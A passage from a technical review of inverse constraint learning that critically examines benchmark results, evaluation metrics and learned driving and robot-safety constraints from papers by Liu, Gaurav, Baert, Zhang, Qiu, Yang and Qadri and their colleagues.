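| BC2L | 33% ± 15 | −0.3 ± 11.2 | 33% ± 15 | 3.8 ± 11.3 |
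| MECL | 31% ± 15 | 1.0 ± 11.5 | 41% ± 17 | 2.2 ± 10.5 |
| VICRL | 24% ± 12 | −0.9 ± 11.8 | 31% ± 15 | 4.6 ± 11.7 |

GACL has the lowest violation rate and by far the lowest reward on both tasks. Liu and colleagues found that cars trained with it left the road much more often than those trained with the other methods. With the toolkit's default rewards, a car that left the road in every episode would score −20, which is close to GACL's results. A car that leaves the road after two seconds has little time to break the limits, so GACL's low violation rates, like those of the robots that barely moved, are not evidence that it learned the limits.

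The rewards of the other three methods are too close to rank. On the speed task, MECL leads VICRL by 1.9 points. Liu and colleagues trained only three policies per method here, compared with five for the robots, because each run takes 10 to 12 hours instead of 2 to 4. If the standard deviations describe the variation between these policies, the standard error of MECL's lead is about 9.5 points, five times the lead.

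The evidence that VICRL violates the limits less often than MECL is somewhat stronger. Liu and colleagues again compared 100 runs of each trained policy and averaged the p-values. The average for the difference in violation rates is 0.017 on the speed task and 0.007 on the distance task. An averaged p-value must be doubled to be valid, and both stay below 0.05 after doubling. VICRL's advantage in reward over BC2L and MECL on the distance task is no longer significant after this correction. Even the valid results compare particular policies rather than the methods in general. With three policies per method, a signed-rank test on the policies could not give a p-value below 0.25.

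Liu and colleagues conclude that VICRL achieves a low violation rate with satisfactory rewards. "Low" is generous, since VICRL broke the speed limit in about a quarter of episodes and the distance limit in nearly a third. They also plot an upper bound on the reward and the performance of a PPO-Lagrange agent that knows the limits, and acknowledge that the methods have plenty of room to improve.

### Collisions and driving off the road

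The rewards also reflect how hard the driving itself is. With the default reward values, a car that never broke the limit would average 2 points if it reached the goal in 40% of episodes, left the road in 40% and crashed in 20%. BC2L, MECL and VICRL score in this range, so many of their episodes may end in failures unrelated to the hidden limit.

Liu and colleagues plot collision, off-road, time-out and goal-reaching rates during training but do not give final figures. They say that failure to prevent collisions is a main limitation of the current methods, especially with the distance limit. A car that kept 20 m from every other vehicle could not collide with one, but in replayed traffic, slowing down to keep that distance from the car in front can bring the car behind too close.

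The toolkit's own experiments suggest that these problems are not specific to constraint learning. With default settings for observations and rewards, Wang and colleagues' agents reached the goal in 40% to 85% of episodes on the same recordings, even though they had no hidden limit to infer. The choice of reward also affected their results more than the choice of actions or vehicle model. A new method could therefore score much higher on the highway tasks simply because its agents drive better, just as better walking may have raised scores on the robot tasks.

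### Both limits at once

Liu and colleagues also ran a test in which they hid both limits and generated demonstrations with an agent that obeyed both. The imitation policies collected much less reward than in the single-limit tasks, but their violation rates did not change noticeably.

The reward could be lower even if the methods drove just as well and learned just as much, because feasible reward stops accumulating at the first violation of any limit, and two limits give more chances for a violation. For example, if VICRL broke the speed limit in 24% of episodes and the distance limit in 31%, as in the separate tasks, and the violations were independent, it would break at least one limit in 48% of episodes and its feasible reward would fall.

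Stable violation rates also do not show that a method has recovered two separate rules. The baselines' constraint networks output a single value for whether a state and action are allowed. If a network rejects fast driving close to other cars, that value does not show whether the cause is the speed, the distance or the combination. One could find out by varying the speed on an empty road, and then varying the distance at a low speed.

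### Limits that are too strict

Even a perfect score on the speed task would leave the learned limit uncertain. At the true limit of 40 m/s, a car covers the 420 m of recorded road in 10.5 seconds. If the learner has inferred a limit of 36 m/s, the car takes 11.7 seconds and stays below the true limit. When most of the reward is a fixed bonus for arriving, as in the toolkit's default, and the deadline allows the extra 1.2 seconds, the stricter limit barely reduces the reward. A limit that is too lax is easier to detect because agents without a limit tend to exceed 40 m/s to collect more reward, as Liu and colleagues found.

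A learner can also pass the distance task by following a rule about speed. If it has wrongly concluded that driving faster than 25 m/s is forbidden, it will drive at 25 m/s behind a car travelling at 30 m/s, and the gap will grow by 20 m in four seconds. On an open stretch with no car close behind, this looks like careful distance-keeping. In a traffic jam at 10 m/s, the same rule would not prevent it from driving right up to the car in front.

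Liu and colleagues write that a method has to find the relevant feature among 78 inputs and recover the exact threshold, for example 40 m/s. Their highway results do not show whether a method does either. They plotted VICRL's learned cost for the robots but not for the highway. If the cost rose at 36 m/s instead of 40 m/s, a plot would have revealed this error, which the violation rate and the reward do not show.

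### A later test on the same recordings

Later results on the same recordings are not necessarily comparable. In *DRIVE*, Geng, Li and colleagues (2025) include highD among their test data and report a violation rate of 0% for a learned driving constraint. They trained their method on inD, a set of drone recordings of real human driving at German intersections. They count a violation when a step exceeds the cost threshold of the learned constraint. Their planner enforces that same constraint, so the 0% rate mainly shows that the planner works.

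VICRL's 24%, by contrast, measures violations of a limit the learner never saw. Geng and colleagues also describe one of their baselines, MDP-ICL, as better than GACL, BC2L, MECL and VICRL, but they list none of these four among the methods they compare. Their 0% is therefore not an improvement on the benchmark's results, and a method could achieve it with an entirely wrong constraint.

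## Constraints inferred from recorded human driving

The benchmark's highway demonstrations come from agents that Liu and colleagues trained to obey a speed limit of 40 m/s and a minimum gap of 20 m between vehicles. Gaurav and colleagues instead learned soft constraints from human drivers. Nobody knows the drivers' true constraint, so the researchers could only judge whether the result looked plausible. They also ran the same method on synthetic tasks with known constraints, which gives some idea of how far to trust the driving results.

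### How the method sets the limit

Like the other methods, this one alternates between training a policy and adjusting the constraint, but it keeps all the policies it has trained so far. To adjust the cost function $c$, it looks for

$$\max_{c}\ J_{\text{mix}}(c)\quad\text{subject to}\quad J_{E}(c)\le\beta,$$

where $J_{\text{mix}}(c)$ is the average discounted cost of a mixture of those policies, $J_E(c)$ is that of the expert's demonstrations, and $\beta$ is the threshold. In other words, it makes the agents' driving as expensive as possible without letting the human driving cost more than $\beta$ on average. In practice, Gaurav and colleagues minimise

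$$-J_{\text{mix}}(c)+\lambda\max\big(0,\ J_E(c)-\beta\big)$$

with $\lambda=15$. They also train a density model on the expert's data, so that agent trajectories that already resemble the expert's get little weight.

Because the cost network's outputs lie between 0 and 1, the ideal solution ranks all states by the ratio of agent visits to human visits and assigns a cost of 1 from the top of the list down, until the human drivers' cost reaches the allowance $\beta$. The learned constraint therefore depends on $\beta$, where the humans drive, and where the agents drive, which depends on the assumed reward.

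The objective has no term that keeps the constraint small, so the method tends to forbid as much as the threshold $\beta$ permits. When Gaurav and colleagues raised $\beta$ from 0.99 to 2.99 and 5.99 on two grid worlds, more cells received high costs, as they had predicted. They can use the expert's own threshold when the expert is generated, but they have to choose one for human drivers, and that choice affects how strict the learned rule is.

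### Following distance

The first driving experiment uses about 100 human trajectories from a single highD scenario. The code that Gaurav and colleagues published includes recording 17 for this experiment. The agent starts at the left end of the road and has to reach the right end without hitting another car. It observes 14 features but controls only its acceleration. The constraint network takes two inputs, the car's speed and the centre-to-centre distance to the car in front. The threshold is 0.1.

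Gaurav and colleagues' method and the two baselines, GACL and MECL, all learned that the required distance grows with speed. At 20 m/s, the distance is roughly 60 to 80 m for all three, or 3 to 4 seconds of travel. Near 40 m/s, it is 125 to 150 m for Gaurav and colleagues' method, still 3 to 4 seconds, and 160 to 180 m for the baselines.

Gaurav and colleagues prefer their own map because it forbids fewer of the states that human drivers visited, and because it never forbids very large distances, whereas both baselines do in places. In their conference slides, they call their constraints "more reasonable" than the baselines'. The second reason is good evidence against the baselines, since no safety rule would forbid staying far behind another car. The first is weaker, because a map that forbade nothing would do best by that measure.

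The growth of the distance with speed is weak evidence of the method's quality. Drivers tend to go faster when the road ahead is clear, so any model of where people drive would probably show the same slope. The choice of inputs also partly produces this relationship, since the network receives only speed and distance.

The learned distances are also surprisingly large. The usual two-second advice gives a gap of 40 m at 20 m/s, or about 45 m between the centres of two cars, which the learned rule forbids as too short. One reason may be the method's tendency to forbid as much as it can, and another may be light traffic in the one scenario used.

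The agent's inability to steer could also contribute. A human who catches up with a slower car can change lanes before getting close to it. The agent can only brake or stay behind, so its early policies spend time at short distances. The method attributes this difference to a rule against short distances, although the humans were only overtaking.

### Changing lanes

For the second experiment, Gaurav and colleagues used exiD, another set of German highway recordings. They randomly chose five scenarios and kept about 1,000 trajectories in which a car changes lanes once with no other vehicle in the way. The simulation contains only the agent's car. The state is the signed distance $d$ from the centre of the target lane, the action is the sideways speed $v$, and the goal is to reach the target lane.

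The learned constraint mostly forbids moving away from the target lane. At 10 m from the lane, the car must move sideways towards it at 1 m/s or faster, while at 2.5 m it may move in either direction. Gaurav and colleagues consider this reasonable because a car has to move left to reach a lane on its left. GACL's constraint was blurred and forbade some of the human drivers' behavior, and MECL produced no usable constraint.

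But this rule against steering right is hardly a constraint, because a driver who wants to be in the left lane steers left anyway. A maximum sideways speed would be more useful, since an agent trying to change lanes quickly would have reason to exceed it, but Gaurav and colleagues do not report one. The experiment also cannot show how large a gap drivers require in the target lane, because the selection removed cases with other cars in that lane.

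The part of the rule that applies at 10 m is probably extrapolation. Motorway lanes are less than 4 m wide, so a car that changes lanes once usually starts about 4 m from the centre of its target lane. Few of the human trajectories are likely to include a point 10 m from that centre.

### When a wrong reward looks like a constraint

Gaurav and colleagues expect that if the demonstrations are not optimal, their method will find some other constraint under which they are. The same applies if the experimenter assumes the wrong reward. For example, suppose a driver on an empty road with no speed limit cares about both time and fuel. The driver's cost per metre at speed $v$ is

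$$\frac{w}{v}+kv^{2},$$

where $w$ is the value of time and $kv^2$ is the fuel needed to overcome air resistance. The best speed is $v^{*}=(w/2k)^{1/3}$. Suppose that this is 30 m/s when $w=1$.

Suppose an experimenter assumes that a driver cares only about travel time. Agents trained on this assumption drive as fast as they can, but the recorded driver never goes above 30 m/s, so the learner infers a speed limit of 30 m/s. Under this limit, the agent drives exactly like the human, and it would also match new recordings of the same driver on ordinary days.

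The error appears when the driver is late. If time is worth twice as much to the driver, the best speed rises by a factor of $2^{1/3}$ to 37.8 m/s, but the learner still predicts 30 m/s, which would be correct if the limit were real. Demonstrations from drivers with different known levels of urgency could therefore help distinguish a constraint from a missing part of the reward, but drone recordings do not show who is in a hurry.

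### Measuring the constraint and the behaviour

Gaurav and colleagues define two measures. The constraint mean squared error compares the true cost function $c$ with the learned one $\hat c$ at every point of an evenly spaced grid $G$ over the network's inputs:

$$\text{CMSE}=\frac{1}{|G|}\sum_{x\in G}\big(c(x)-\hat c(x)\big)^2.$$

The normalised accrual dissimilarity compares where the learner and the expert go. Let $\rho_\pi(x)$ and $\rho_E(x)$ be the shares of their time that they spend at grid point $x$. The measure is the Wasserstein distance between these two distributions,

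$$\text{NAD}=\min_{\Gamma\ge 0}\sum_{x,y}\Gamma(x,y)\,d(x,y),\qquad \sum_y\Gamma(x,y)=\rho_\pi(x),\quad \sum_x\Gamma(x,y)=\rho_E(y).$$

Here $\Gamma(x,y)$ is the share of visits moved from $x$ to $y$, and $d(x,y)$ is the distance between them. If the visits were piles of sand, this would be the least work needed to turn the learner's pile into the expert's.

The dissimilarity can be computed on human data because it requires only the two sets of visited states. Gaurav and colleagues specify the grids for both driving tasks but plot the visited states instead of giving a score. The error requires the true cost function, so it can be computed only for the synthetic tasks.

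The table gives the error and, after the slash, the dissimilarity for six such tasks, averaged over five seeds. Two are 7-by-7 grids. In two others, a cart balances a pole. In the first, the cart must stay at or to the right of 0.2, and in the second, it may not push further outward once it is 1 or more from the middle. The last two are the Ant and Half-Cheetah with the limit moved from −3 to −1.

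| Task | GACL | MECL | Gaurav and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grid A | 0.31 / 1.76 | 0.11 / 1.73 | 0.08 / 0.36 |
| Grid B | 0.25 / 1.29 | 0.21 / 2.15 | 0.04 / 1.26 |
| Cart, right side | 0.12 / 1.80 | 0.21 / 12.32 | 0.02 / 1.63 |
| Cart, middle | 0.25 / 7.23 | 0.27 / 13.21 | 0.08 / 3.04 |
| Ant | 0.17 / 8.02 | 0.41 / 9.50 | 0.07 / 6.84 |
| Half-Cheetah | 0.20 / 14.38 | 0.35 / 7.50 | 0.05 / 10.16 |

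Gaurav and colleagues' method has the lowest error on every task. On Grid B, it and GACL match the expert's behaviour about equally well (dissimilarities of 1.26 and 1.29), although GACL's error is six times as large, so the behaviour alone gives no reason to prefer either constraint. MECL's better match on Half-Cheetah may be due to chance, because the dissimilarities vary widely between seeds (standard deviations of 4.97 and 7.49).

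The difference between the measures is clearer when the agent's moves sometimes go wrong. When Gaurav and colleagues gave the agent on Grid A a 30% chance of moving in a random wrong direction, the error in their method's inferred constraint fell from 0.08 to 0.03, but the dissimilarity in behaviour rose from 0.36 to 1.13. They attribute the lower error to the agents visiting a wider range of states, which gives the method more places to learn about. On human data, only the dissimilarity would have been available.

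The dissimilarity also depends on the units of the grid, so scores on different tasks are not comparable. The Half-Cheetah's grid covers positions from −5 to 5, which means no visit would have to move more than 10 units, but GACL scores 14.38. The distances are probably counted in grid steps of 0.1.

### What counts as a low error

A learner can get a low error without having learned anything, so an error of 0.2 is not necessarily good. If the true costs are 0 or 1, a learner that forbids nothing has an error equal to the share of forbidden grid points. On Gaurav and colleagues' grids, this share is 0.40 for the two robots, 0.53 for the cart on the right side and 0.31 for the cart in the middle. MECL's error of 0.41 on the Ant is therefore no better than forbidding nothing. A learner that outputs 0.5 everywhere gets 0.25, which is also GACL's error on Grid B and with the cart in the middle.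 Gaurav and colleagues' own method has errors from 0.02 to 0.08 on the carts and robots, well below all of these values.

With costs of 0 and 1, the error is one minus the accuracy, so it also favours learners that forbid too few states when few are truly forbidden. In the earlier 49-cell example, a learner that forbids nothing has an error of 5/49, or 0.10, while the learner that found four of the five forbidden cells but wrongly flagged 11 allowed cells has an error of 12/49, or 0.24.

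The error also depends on the range of the grid. If the Half-Cheetah's grid ran from −5 to 50 instead of −5 to 5, a constraint that forbids nothing would have an error of 0.07 instead of 0.40, because it would correctly label most of the added points as allowed.

Multiplying $c$ and $\beta$ by the same positive number also changes the error, even though it leaves the allowed policies unchanged. In the 49-cell example, a learner that finds all five forbidden cells but gives them a cost of 0.5, with half the true threshold, has an error of 5 × 0.25/49, or about 0.03. With a tenth of the true cost and threshold, the error is 0.08, almost as bad as forbidding nothing, although the constraint is still equivalent to the true one.

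Multiplying a cost function and its threshold by the same positive number leaves the constraint unchanged, so Gaurav and colleagues fix the threshold in advance. They note that this does not restrict which constraints can be learned if the learned function can take any value, but their network's outputs cannot exceed 1. Fixing the threshold works well when the expert is a trained agent whose threshold is known. Human drivers have no known threshold, so even if a method recovered their true cost function, the error would partly reflect the choice of units. One could reduce this problem by multiplying the learned costs by the number that best fits them to the true costs before computing the error, and by also reporting the score for forbidding nothing.

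### Different limits from the same dataset

Baert, Leroux and Simoens (2023) also infer constraints from highD in *Learning Safety Constraints From Demonstration Using One-Class Decision Trees*. They draw boxes around the states that human drivers visit and treat everything outside them as forbidden. They then train an agent and discard the rules it hardly ever breaks, since a rule that never conflicts with earning reward is unlikely to be a real constraint. The remaining rules are readable and concern speed, the distance to surrounding cars and the distance to the edges of the road.

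One of these rules requires a gap of at least 18.83 m to the car in front at any speed. The table compares it with the rule Gaurav and colleagues learned and with the two-second advice.

| Minimum distance to the car in front | At 20 m/s | At 40 m/s |
|---|---|---|
| Two-second advice | 40 m | 80 m |
| Gaurav and colleagues | 60–80 m | 125–150 m |
| Baert and colleagues | 19 m | 19 m |

At 40 m/s, the two learned limits differ by a factor of about seven, although both come from human driving in the same dataset and both papers present their results as sensible. The limits differ because Baert and colleagues' boxes extend to the edge of the recorded behaviour, including that of drivers who follow closely, while Gaurav and colleagues' method moves the limit inward as far as its allowance permits. The two studies also used different amounts of data. A driver's actual limit, if there is one,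 could lie anywhere between the two learned limits.

The choice of inputs also causes differences, and later work tries to automate that choice. *Techniques to learn constraints from demonstrations* (Gaurav, 2025) selects the inputs with a Kolmogorov–Smirnov test, which checks whether two samples come from the same distribution. The thesis also extends the method to constraints that limit the probability of the cost exceeding a threshold, rather than the average cost. The method still assumes a known reward.

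### Checking a constraint without knowing the true one

Collision rates are the most common substitute for a true constraint. Baert and colleagues found that their agents crashed or left the road less often than agents trained with a standard or hand-tuned reward. *How To Not Drive* (2021) learned constraints from NGSIM, a set of American traffic recordings, and reports a collision rate below 1% when a motion planner uses those constraints. These results are useful for making cars safe, but they don't show what limit human drivers follow, because a car that keeps 40 m away from others and one that keeps 80 m away may both avoid collisions.

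Held-out trajectories provide a more direct test. The experimenter learns the constraint from some drivers and checks how often others break it. For a soft constraint such as Gaurav and colleagues' following distance, the new drivers' average cost should stay close to or below the threshold of 0.1. If it is much higher, the constraint is too strict or fits only the drivers it was learned from. The test cannot detect a constraint that is too lax, because no driver can break a constraint that forbids nothing. The experimenter should therefore also check that the constraint rejects some bad driving, such as simulated crashes.

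Geng and colleagues tested four planners on an inD track that they had not used for training. The planners had collision rates of 3.3% to 3.8% but broke the learned constraint at most 0.08% of the time. On highD, the collision rate was 4.58% and the violation rate was 0.00%. The learned constraint is far too lax, at least as a safety rule, because planners can collide this often while almost never violating it.

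The training objective may be the cause. Geng and colleagues give each transition between states a non-negative cost and train the model to make the costs of human transitions small. The formula they print has no term that makes other costs large, so a cost of zero everywhere would minimize it. Their code may prevent this, and they show maps of one scene in which the forbidden zones come to match the obstacles. But the planners' speed limit, acceleration limit and minimum distance were set by hand, so the planners needed the learned constraint for little else.

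If a learned limit falls outside the range suggested by traffic rules and driving advice, the learner may be wrong, or drivers may ignore the advice. Traffic rules are most useful for checking the form of a constraint, such as whether the required distance grows with speed, as it does in Gaurav and colleagues' result but not in Baert and colleagues' basic rule.

Expert reviewers can find errors that collision rates don't reveal, if they can read the constraint. Baert and colleagues' rules include a minimum speed of 20.67 m/s (74 km/h), which a car would break whenever it slowed for a traffic jam. Another rule, which Baert and colleagues call debatable, pushes the car one lane to the left when the left lane is empty. A reviewer can quickly reject such rules but would find it much harder to judge whether the right following distance is 40 m or 60 m.

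Gaurav and colleagues average their maps over five seeds, which smooths out the randomness of training, but every seed uses the same drivers. The highD recordings come from six sites, so one could also check stability by learning a separate constraint for each site and comparing them. If the required gap were two seconds at one site and four at another, it would probably reflect the traffic more than any limit the drivers share. Agreement between sites would be encouraging but would not rule out a wrong reward, which can produce the same false limit everywhere.

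Researchers could approximate a known constraint by keeping only the recorded trajectories in which the driver always stays at least 2.5 seconds behind the car in front. They could run the learner on those trajectories, check whether it recovers the 2.5-second limit, and then repeat the test with 3.5 seconds. If the learned limit is the same in both tests, the learner is not inferring it from the drivers' following distances.

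## Recovered unsafe regions in continuous control

When experimenters hide an obstacle in a simulator, they can compare the recovered region with the true one, which is impossible with human drivers. A continuous space has infinitely many states, so they have to choose a finite number to test, and this choice affects the score. They also have to decide what counts as the true region, because a moving robot can be certain to crash well before it touches the obstacle.

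### Estimating overlap from sampled states

One option is to divide the space into cells. *Learning Constraints from Demonstrations* (2018) does this for the learning itself, searching for an unsafe set of cells consistent with safe demonstrations and with trajectories inferred to be unsafe. But grids grow quickly with the number of dimensions. With 161 points per axis, a grid over a plane has about 26,000 points, while a grid over the seven joint angles of a robot arm has about 3 × 10¹⁵.

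Random sampling avoids this growth. Experimenters draw $n$ states, check each against the true and the learned constraint, and compute precision, recall and intersection over union from the counts. If a share $p$ of all states has some property, the standard error of the estimated share is $\sqrt{p(1-p)/n}$ in any number of dimensions. But if the forbidden region is small, few samples may land in it.

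Suppose a room measures 10 m by 10 m and has a round obstacle with a radius of 1 m in the middle. A learner marks a circle with a radius of 1.2 m around the same point. Its scores depend on where the test states come from:

| Test states | Accuracy | Precision | Recall | Intersection over union |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whole room | 0.986 | 0.69 | 1.00 | 0.69 |
| Ring within 0.2 m of the obstacle's edge | 0.45 | 0.45 | 1.00 | 0.45 |
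| Straight walk across the room, through the obstacle's centre | 0.96 | 0.83 | 1.00 | 0.83 |
| Walks by a policy that obeys the learned constraint | 1.00 | undefined | undefined | undefined |

Accuracy over the whole room is high because most of the space is allowed, as in the grid worlds. In a room four times as large, the accuracy of the 1.2 m circle would rise to 0.997, but the intersection over union would stay at 0.69.

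Samples near the edge are sensitive to small errors in its position, but they also make those errors look larger than they are. In the ring, a learner that marks no states as unsafe has an accuracy of 0.55, higher than the learner that found the obstacle. These samples would also miss any safe states wrongly marked as unsafe in the corners of the room. The states visited by the policy that obeys the learned constraint reveal none of the errors, because all the errors are inside the marked circle, which the policy never enters.

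Estimating intersection over union also takes more samples than estimating accuracy. Of 2,500 states sampled from the whole room, about 79 fall in the obstacle and 35 are false alarms. The standard error is then about 0.002 for accuracy but 0.04 for intersection over union.

### Choosing demonstrations that touch the boundary

Qiu, Chiu and Chou (2025), in *Active Constraint Learning in High Dimensions from Demonstrations*, measure accuracy over randomly sampled states. Their learner chooses the start and goal of each new demonstration, and it represents the constraint as a Gaussian process, a probability distribution over functions that gives an estimate and an uncertainty at every point. It repeats four steps:

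1. Find the points where the existing demonstrations touch the unknown constraint. The demonstrator prefers short paths, so if the dynamics and the known constraints cannot explain a bend, the unknown constraint must be responsible.
2. Fit the Gaussian process to these points and to the estimated direction of the boundary there.
3. Draw several plausible constraints from the process and find the most uncertain point on the boundary of each.
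4. Request demonstrations whose start and goal make the path likely to press against the boundary at that point.

The baseline samples its demonstrations at random. The table gives the share of test states that each approach labelled correctly for each obstacle shape.

| Simulated system | Chosen demonstrations | Random demonstrations |
|---|---|---|
| Unicycle | 0.9996, 1.0, 0.9956 | 0.9788, 0.9912, 0.9492 |
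| Point mass in two dimensions | 0.9952, 0.9960, 0.9956, 0.9762 | 0.9900, 0.9868, 0.9652, 0.9692 |
| Point mass in three dimensions | 0.9914 | 0.9724 |
| Quadcopter | 0.9919 | 0.9423 |

The differences look small because both approaches label the easy states correctly, so error counts are more informative. Choosing the demonstrations reduced wrong labels from 127 to 11 out of 2,500 on the third unicycle obstacle, and from about 1,560 to 220 out of 27,000 on the quadcopter. Qiu and colleagues found that the improvement was mainly near the obstacle boundaries.

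However, accuracy alone does not determine how well the recovered and true regions overlap. The fourth obstacle in the point-mass test is a 10-by-8-unit rectangle, and the learner mislabelled 2.4% of states. If the states were sampled from a 20-by-20 square, the intersection over union would be about 0.88 or 0.89. For a 40-by-40 square, it would be between 0.52 and 0.68, depending on whether the errors were misses or false alarms.

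Qiu and colleagues also tested a robot arm with seven joints, in simulation and on hardware. They show slices of the recovered region but do not report its accuracy, because a seven-dimensional space is difficult to sample. Few samples would fall inside an obstacle that fills a tiny part of that space. But if the obstacle fills several per cent, 27,000 random joint positions would give as precise an estimate as in three dimensions.

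### Maze overlap and the placement of the threshold

Zhang and colleagues report intersection over union in four continuous mazes, where a point mass must reach a goal without entering a hidden region. Their method, CF-KKT, learns only from safe demonstrations. It fits a dynamics model, simulates random changes to the expert's actions, and keeps the resulting trajectories that appear to earn more reward than the expert's. If the expert is optimal and the model is exact, each of these trajectories must break the constraint somewhere, because otherwise the expert would have taken it. CF-KKT then raises the constraint function along these trajectories and keeps it low along the demonstrations.

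The main baseline, ICSDICE, also receives 7,000 steps of suboptimal behaviour that may include violations. For each maze, the table gives the recovered region's overlap with the true unsafe region and the share of time steps on which a planner using the learned map broke the true constraint. The last column gives that share for the same planner using the true map.

| Maze | Overlap, CF-KKT | Overlap, ICSDICE | Violations, CF-KKT | Violations, ICSDICE | Violations, true map |
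|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Obstacle | 0.59 | 0.28 | 4.2% | 17.4% | 1.8% |
| Wide | 0.72 | 0.60 | 8.5% | 20.0% | 3.2% |
| Disk | 0.82 | 0.43 | 8.0% | 14.0% | 0.0% |
| Zigzag | 0.70 | 0.40 | 9.3% | 20.9% | 6.0% |

CF-KKT's mean overlap is 0.707, compared with 0.425 for ICSDICE and 0.379 for SMODICE, an imitation method that Zhang and colleagues adapted to produce a map. The true-map column separates errors in the map from errors in following the planned path. The controller sometimes cuts corners, so it commits violations in three of the mazes even with the true map.

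The mazes rank differently by overlap than by safety. CF-KKT has its best overlap on Disk, yet its violation rate there is 8 percentage points higher than the true map's, the largest gap among the four mazes. On Obstacle, where its overlap is worst, the gap is 2.4 points. A planner looking for a short route tends to pass close to the edge of the marked region, so a thin strip of missed states there can cause many violations while barely reducing the overlap.

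The overlap scores also depend on how Zhang and colleagues turned each learned function into a region. The methods use different scales, so the researchers marked the 15% of grid points with the highest values for each method. This fixes the region's size regardless of what the method learned, so a method whose own threshold would forbid the entire maze could still score well if it ranked the points correctly.

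Fixing the size at 15% also limits the score. If the true region covers 10% of the maze, even a perfect ranking gets only 10/15, or 0.67. The score on Disk is 0.815, so the true region there must cover between about 12% and 18% of the maze. The Obstacle score of 0.59 is possible if the true region covers anywhere from about 9% to 25%, so it could be close to the maximum or well below it.

The placement of the threshold matters more in the robot experiments, where the policy uses the learned function's own threshold. Zhang and colleagues measure ranking there by the area under the ROC curve (AUC), the probability that a random unsafe state gets a higher value than a random safe one. Training on the simulated shortcuts alone gave the best mean AUC, 0.778, but the resulting constraint rejected every test transition on all five robots. The Half-Cheetah policy trained under it had no violations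 and a return of −3. The complete method had a slightly lower mean AUC, 0.749, but the share of transitions it accepted was much closer to the true share. Its Half-Cheetah policy had a return of 2,338 and about 54 violating steps per 1,000.

A method can have an AUC near 1 and still misplace the boundary. On Half-Cheetah, the complete method reached an AUC of 0.993 but accepted only 36% of the test transitions, while the true limit allowed 51%.

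If the form of the constraint is known, experimenters can directly measure the distance between the recovered and true limits. Zhang and colleagues did this for the position limit of −3, using a variant of their method that learns a single number from one demonstration. The variant estimated the limit as −2.98 on the Half-Cheetah and −2.05 on the Ant, while ICSDICE estimated −1.23 and −3.99. The original robot benchmark lacks this comparison. A demonstration identifies a limit in this way only if it reaches the limit, so the accurate Half-Cheetah estimate presumably depended on a recording in which the robot came close to −3.

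### Barrier functions trained on learned labels

Instead of measuring overlap, Yang and Sibai (2025), in *Learning Neural Control Barrier Functions from Expert Demonstrations using Inverse Constraint Learning*, test whether a recovered region can keep a robot safe. A control barrier function $B(x)$ is at least zero in a region where the robot can remain forever. At each moment, a safety filter takes the action suggested by an ordinary controller and replaces it with the closest action $u$ that satisfies

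$$\dot B(x,u)+\alpha(B(x))\ge 0,$$

where $\dot B$ is the rate of change of $B$ and $\alpha$ is an increasing function with $\alpha(0)=0$. Far inside the safe region, $B$ may fall quickly. At the edge, where $B=0$, it may not fall at all, so the robot cannot leave.

Training such a function requires states labeled safe or unsafe, and Yang and Sibai use ICL to produce the labels. They compare the resulting method, ICL-CBF, with iDBF and ROCBF, which train barrier functions from demonstrations without ICL. They also train a barrier function on ground-truth labels from the expert's own barrier function. The table gives the collision rate and, after the slash, the share of runs that reached the goal.

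| Task | ROCBF | ICL-CBF | Ground-truth labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robot that sets its velocity directly | 0% / 9.8% | 0% / 80.6% | 0% / 86.2% |
| Inverted pendulum | 5.0% / 95.0% | 0.2% / 99.8% | 0.6% / 99.4% |
| Car with fixed speed | 69.3% / 6.4% | 1.8% / 97.6% | 0.3% / 99.6% |
| Quadrotor | 75.0% / 0% | 17.1% / 77.2% | 1.5% / 98.0% |

These results are easier to interpret than most policy comparisons because one column uses ground-truth labels. Both barrier functions learn from the same kind of simulated data and drive the same kind of filter, so most of the difference between them should come from the labels. On the quadrotor, the learned labels evidently contain errors that matter. Part of the problem was a training shortcut that replaced the filter with a search over a coarse grid of actions. Removing it lowered the collision rate from 17.1% to 9.3%.

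Yang and Sibai assess the recovered regions only by eye. For the robot that sets its velocity directly, the learned constraint covers the round obstacle but also marks distant areas as unsafe, because the 150 demonstrations are concentrated around the obstacle. The collision rate is zero, although an overlap score over the whole space would heavily penalise these extra areas.

The results also depend strongly on the cut-off between safe and unsafe labels, which ranges from 0.3 to 0.6 across the tasks. Yang and Sibai recommend choosing it by testing several values on validation data. If the test counts collisions, someone must know which states are collisions, and an unstated rule such as "no tailgating" would be hard to check this way.

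A barrier function usually needs an unsafe region larger than the obstacle itself, because a filter has to intervene while the robot can still avoid a collision. Yang and Sibai therefore want ICL to recover the region from which failure is inevitable. Qadri and colleagues argue that ICL recovers this region whether or not that is the goal.

### A car that can no longer stop

A car travelling at speed $v$ with a maximum deceleration of $a$ needs a distance of

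$$d=\frac{v^2}{2a}$$

to stop. At 20 m/s with brakes that manage 5 m/s², this is 40 m. If the car is 30 m from a wall and cannot steer around it, it will hit the wall whatever the driver does. With brakes that manage 8 m/s², the car needs only 25 m and can still stop.

The wall is the failure set for both cars. Each car's backward reachable tube also contains every combination of distance and speed from which that car can no longer stop in time. The state "30 m away at 20 m/s" is in the tube for the car with weak brakes but not for the car with strong brakes.

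A careful driver of the car with weak brakes never enters that state, so a learner may mark it as forbidden. The label is correct for that car, because any policy that passes through the state will crash. A score that counts only the wall as forbidden would count the label as a false positive.

Such false alarms can dominate the score. Suppose the wall is 10 m thick and the test states cover the wall, the 90 m in front of it, and speeds towards it from 0 to 20 m/s. Measured against the wall, a learner that recovers the exact tube for the car with weak brakes would score 0.43 on both precision and intersection over union. The exact tube for the car with strong brakes would score 0.55 on both, even though each learner correctly identifies which states are safe for its car.

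### The lemma and the one-step theorem

Qadri and colleagues first prove that safe demonstrations cannot distinguish the two regions. Let $\mathcal F$ be the failure set and $\mathrm{BRT}(\mathcal F)$ its tube, and let $P(\pi)$ be any measure of how well a policy performs. Their lemma states that

$$\operatorname*{argmax}_{\pi\text{ avoids }\mathcal F}P(\pi)=\operatorname*{argmax}_{\pi\text{ avoids }\mathrm{BRT}(\mathcal F)}P(\pi).$$

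The proof is that a policy avoids one region exactly when it avoids the other.

The lemma leaves open which of the two regions a learner will choose. The theorem answers this for one idealised algorithm, which needs only a single round:

1. The expert maximises reward plus entropy (a bonus for random behaviour) without entering the failure set.
2. The learner starts with no constraint and maximises the same sum.
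3. A classifier compares the states that the two policies visit and gives each state $s$ the value

$$\hat c_1(s)=\log\frac{\rho_{\text{learner}}(s)}{\rho_{\text{expert}}(s)},$$

where $\rho(s)$ is how often a policy visits the state.

The entropy bonus makes the unconstrained learner visit every state at least occasionally, and it makes the expert visit every state outside the tube. The expert never enters the tube, so the denominator is zero there and the value is infinite. The value is finite everywhere else.

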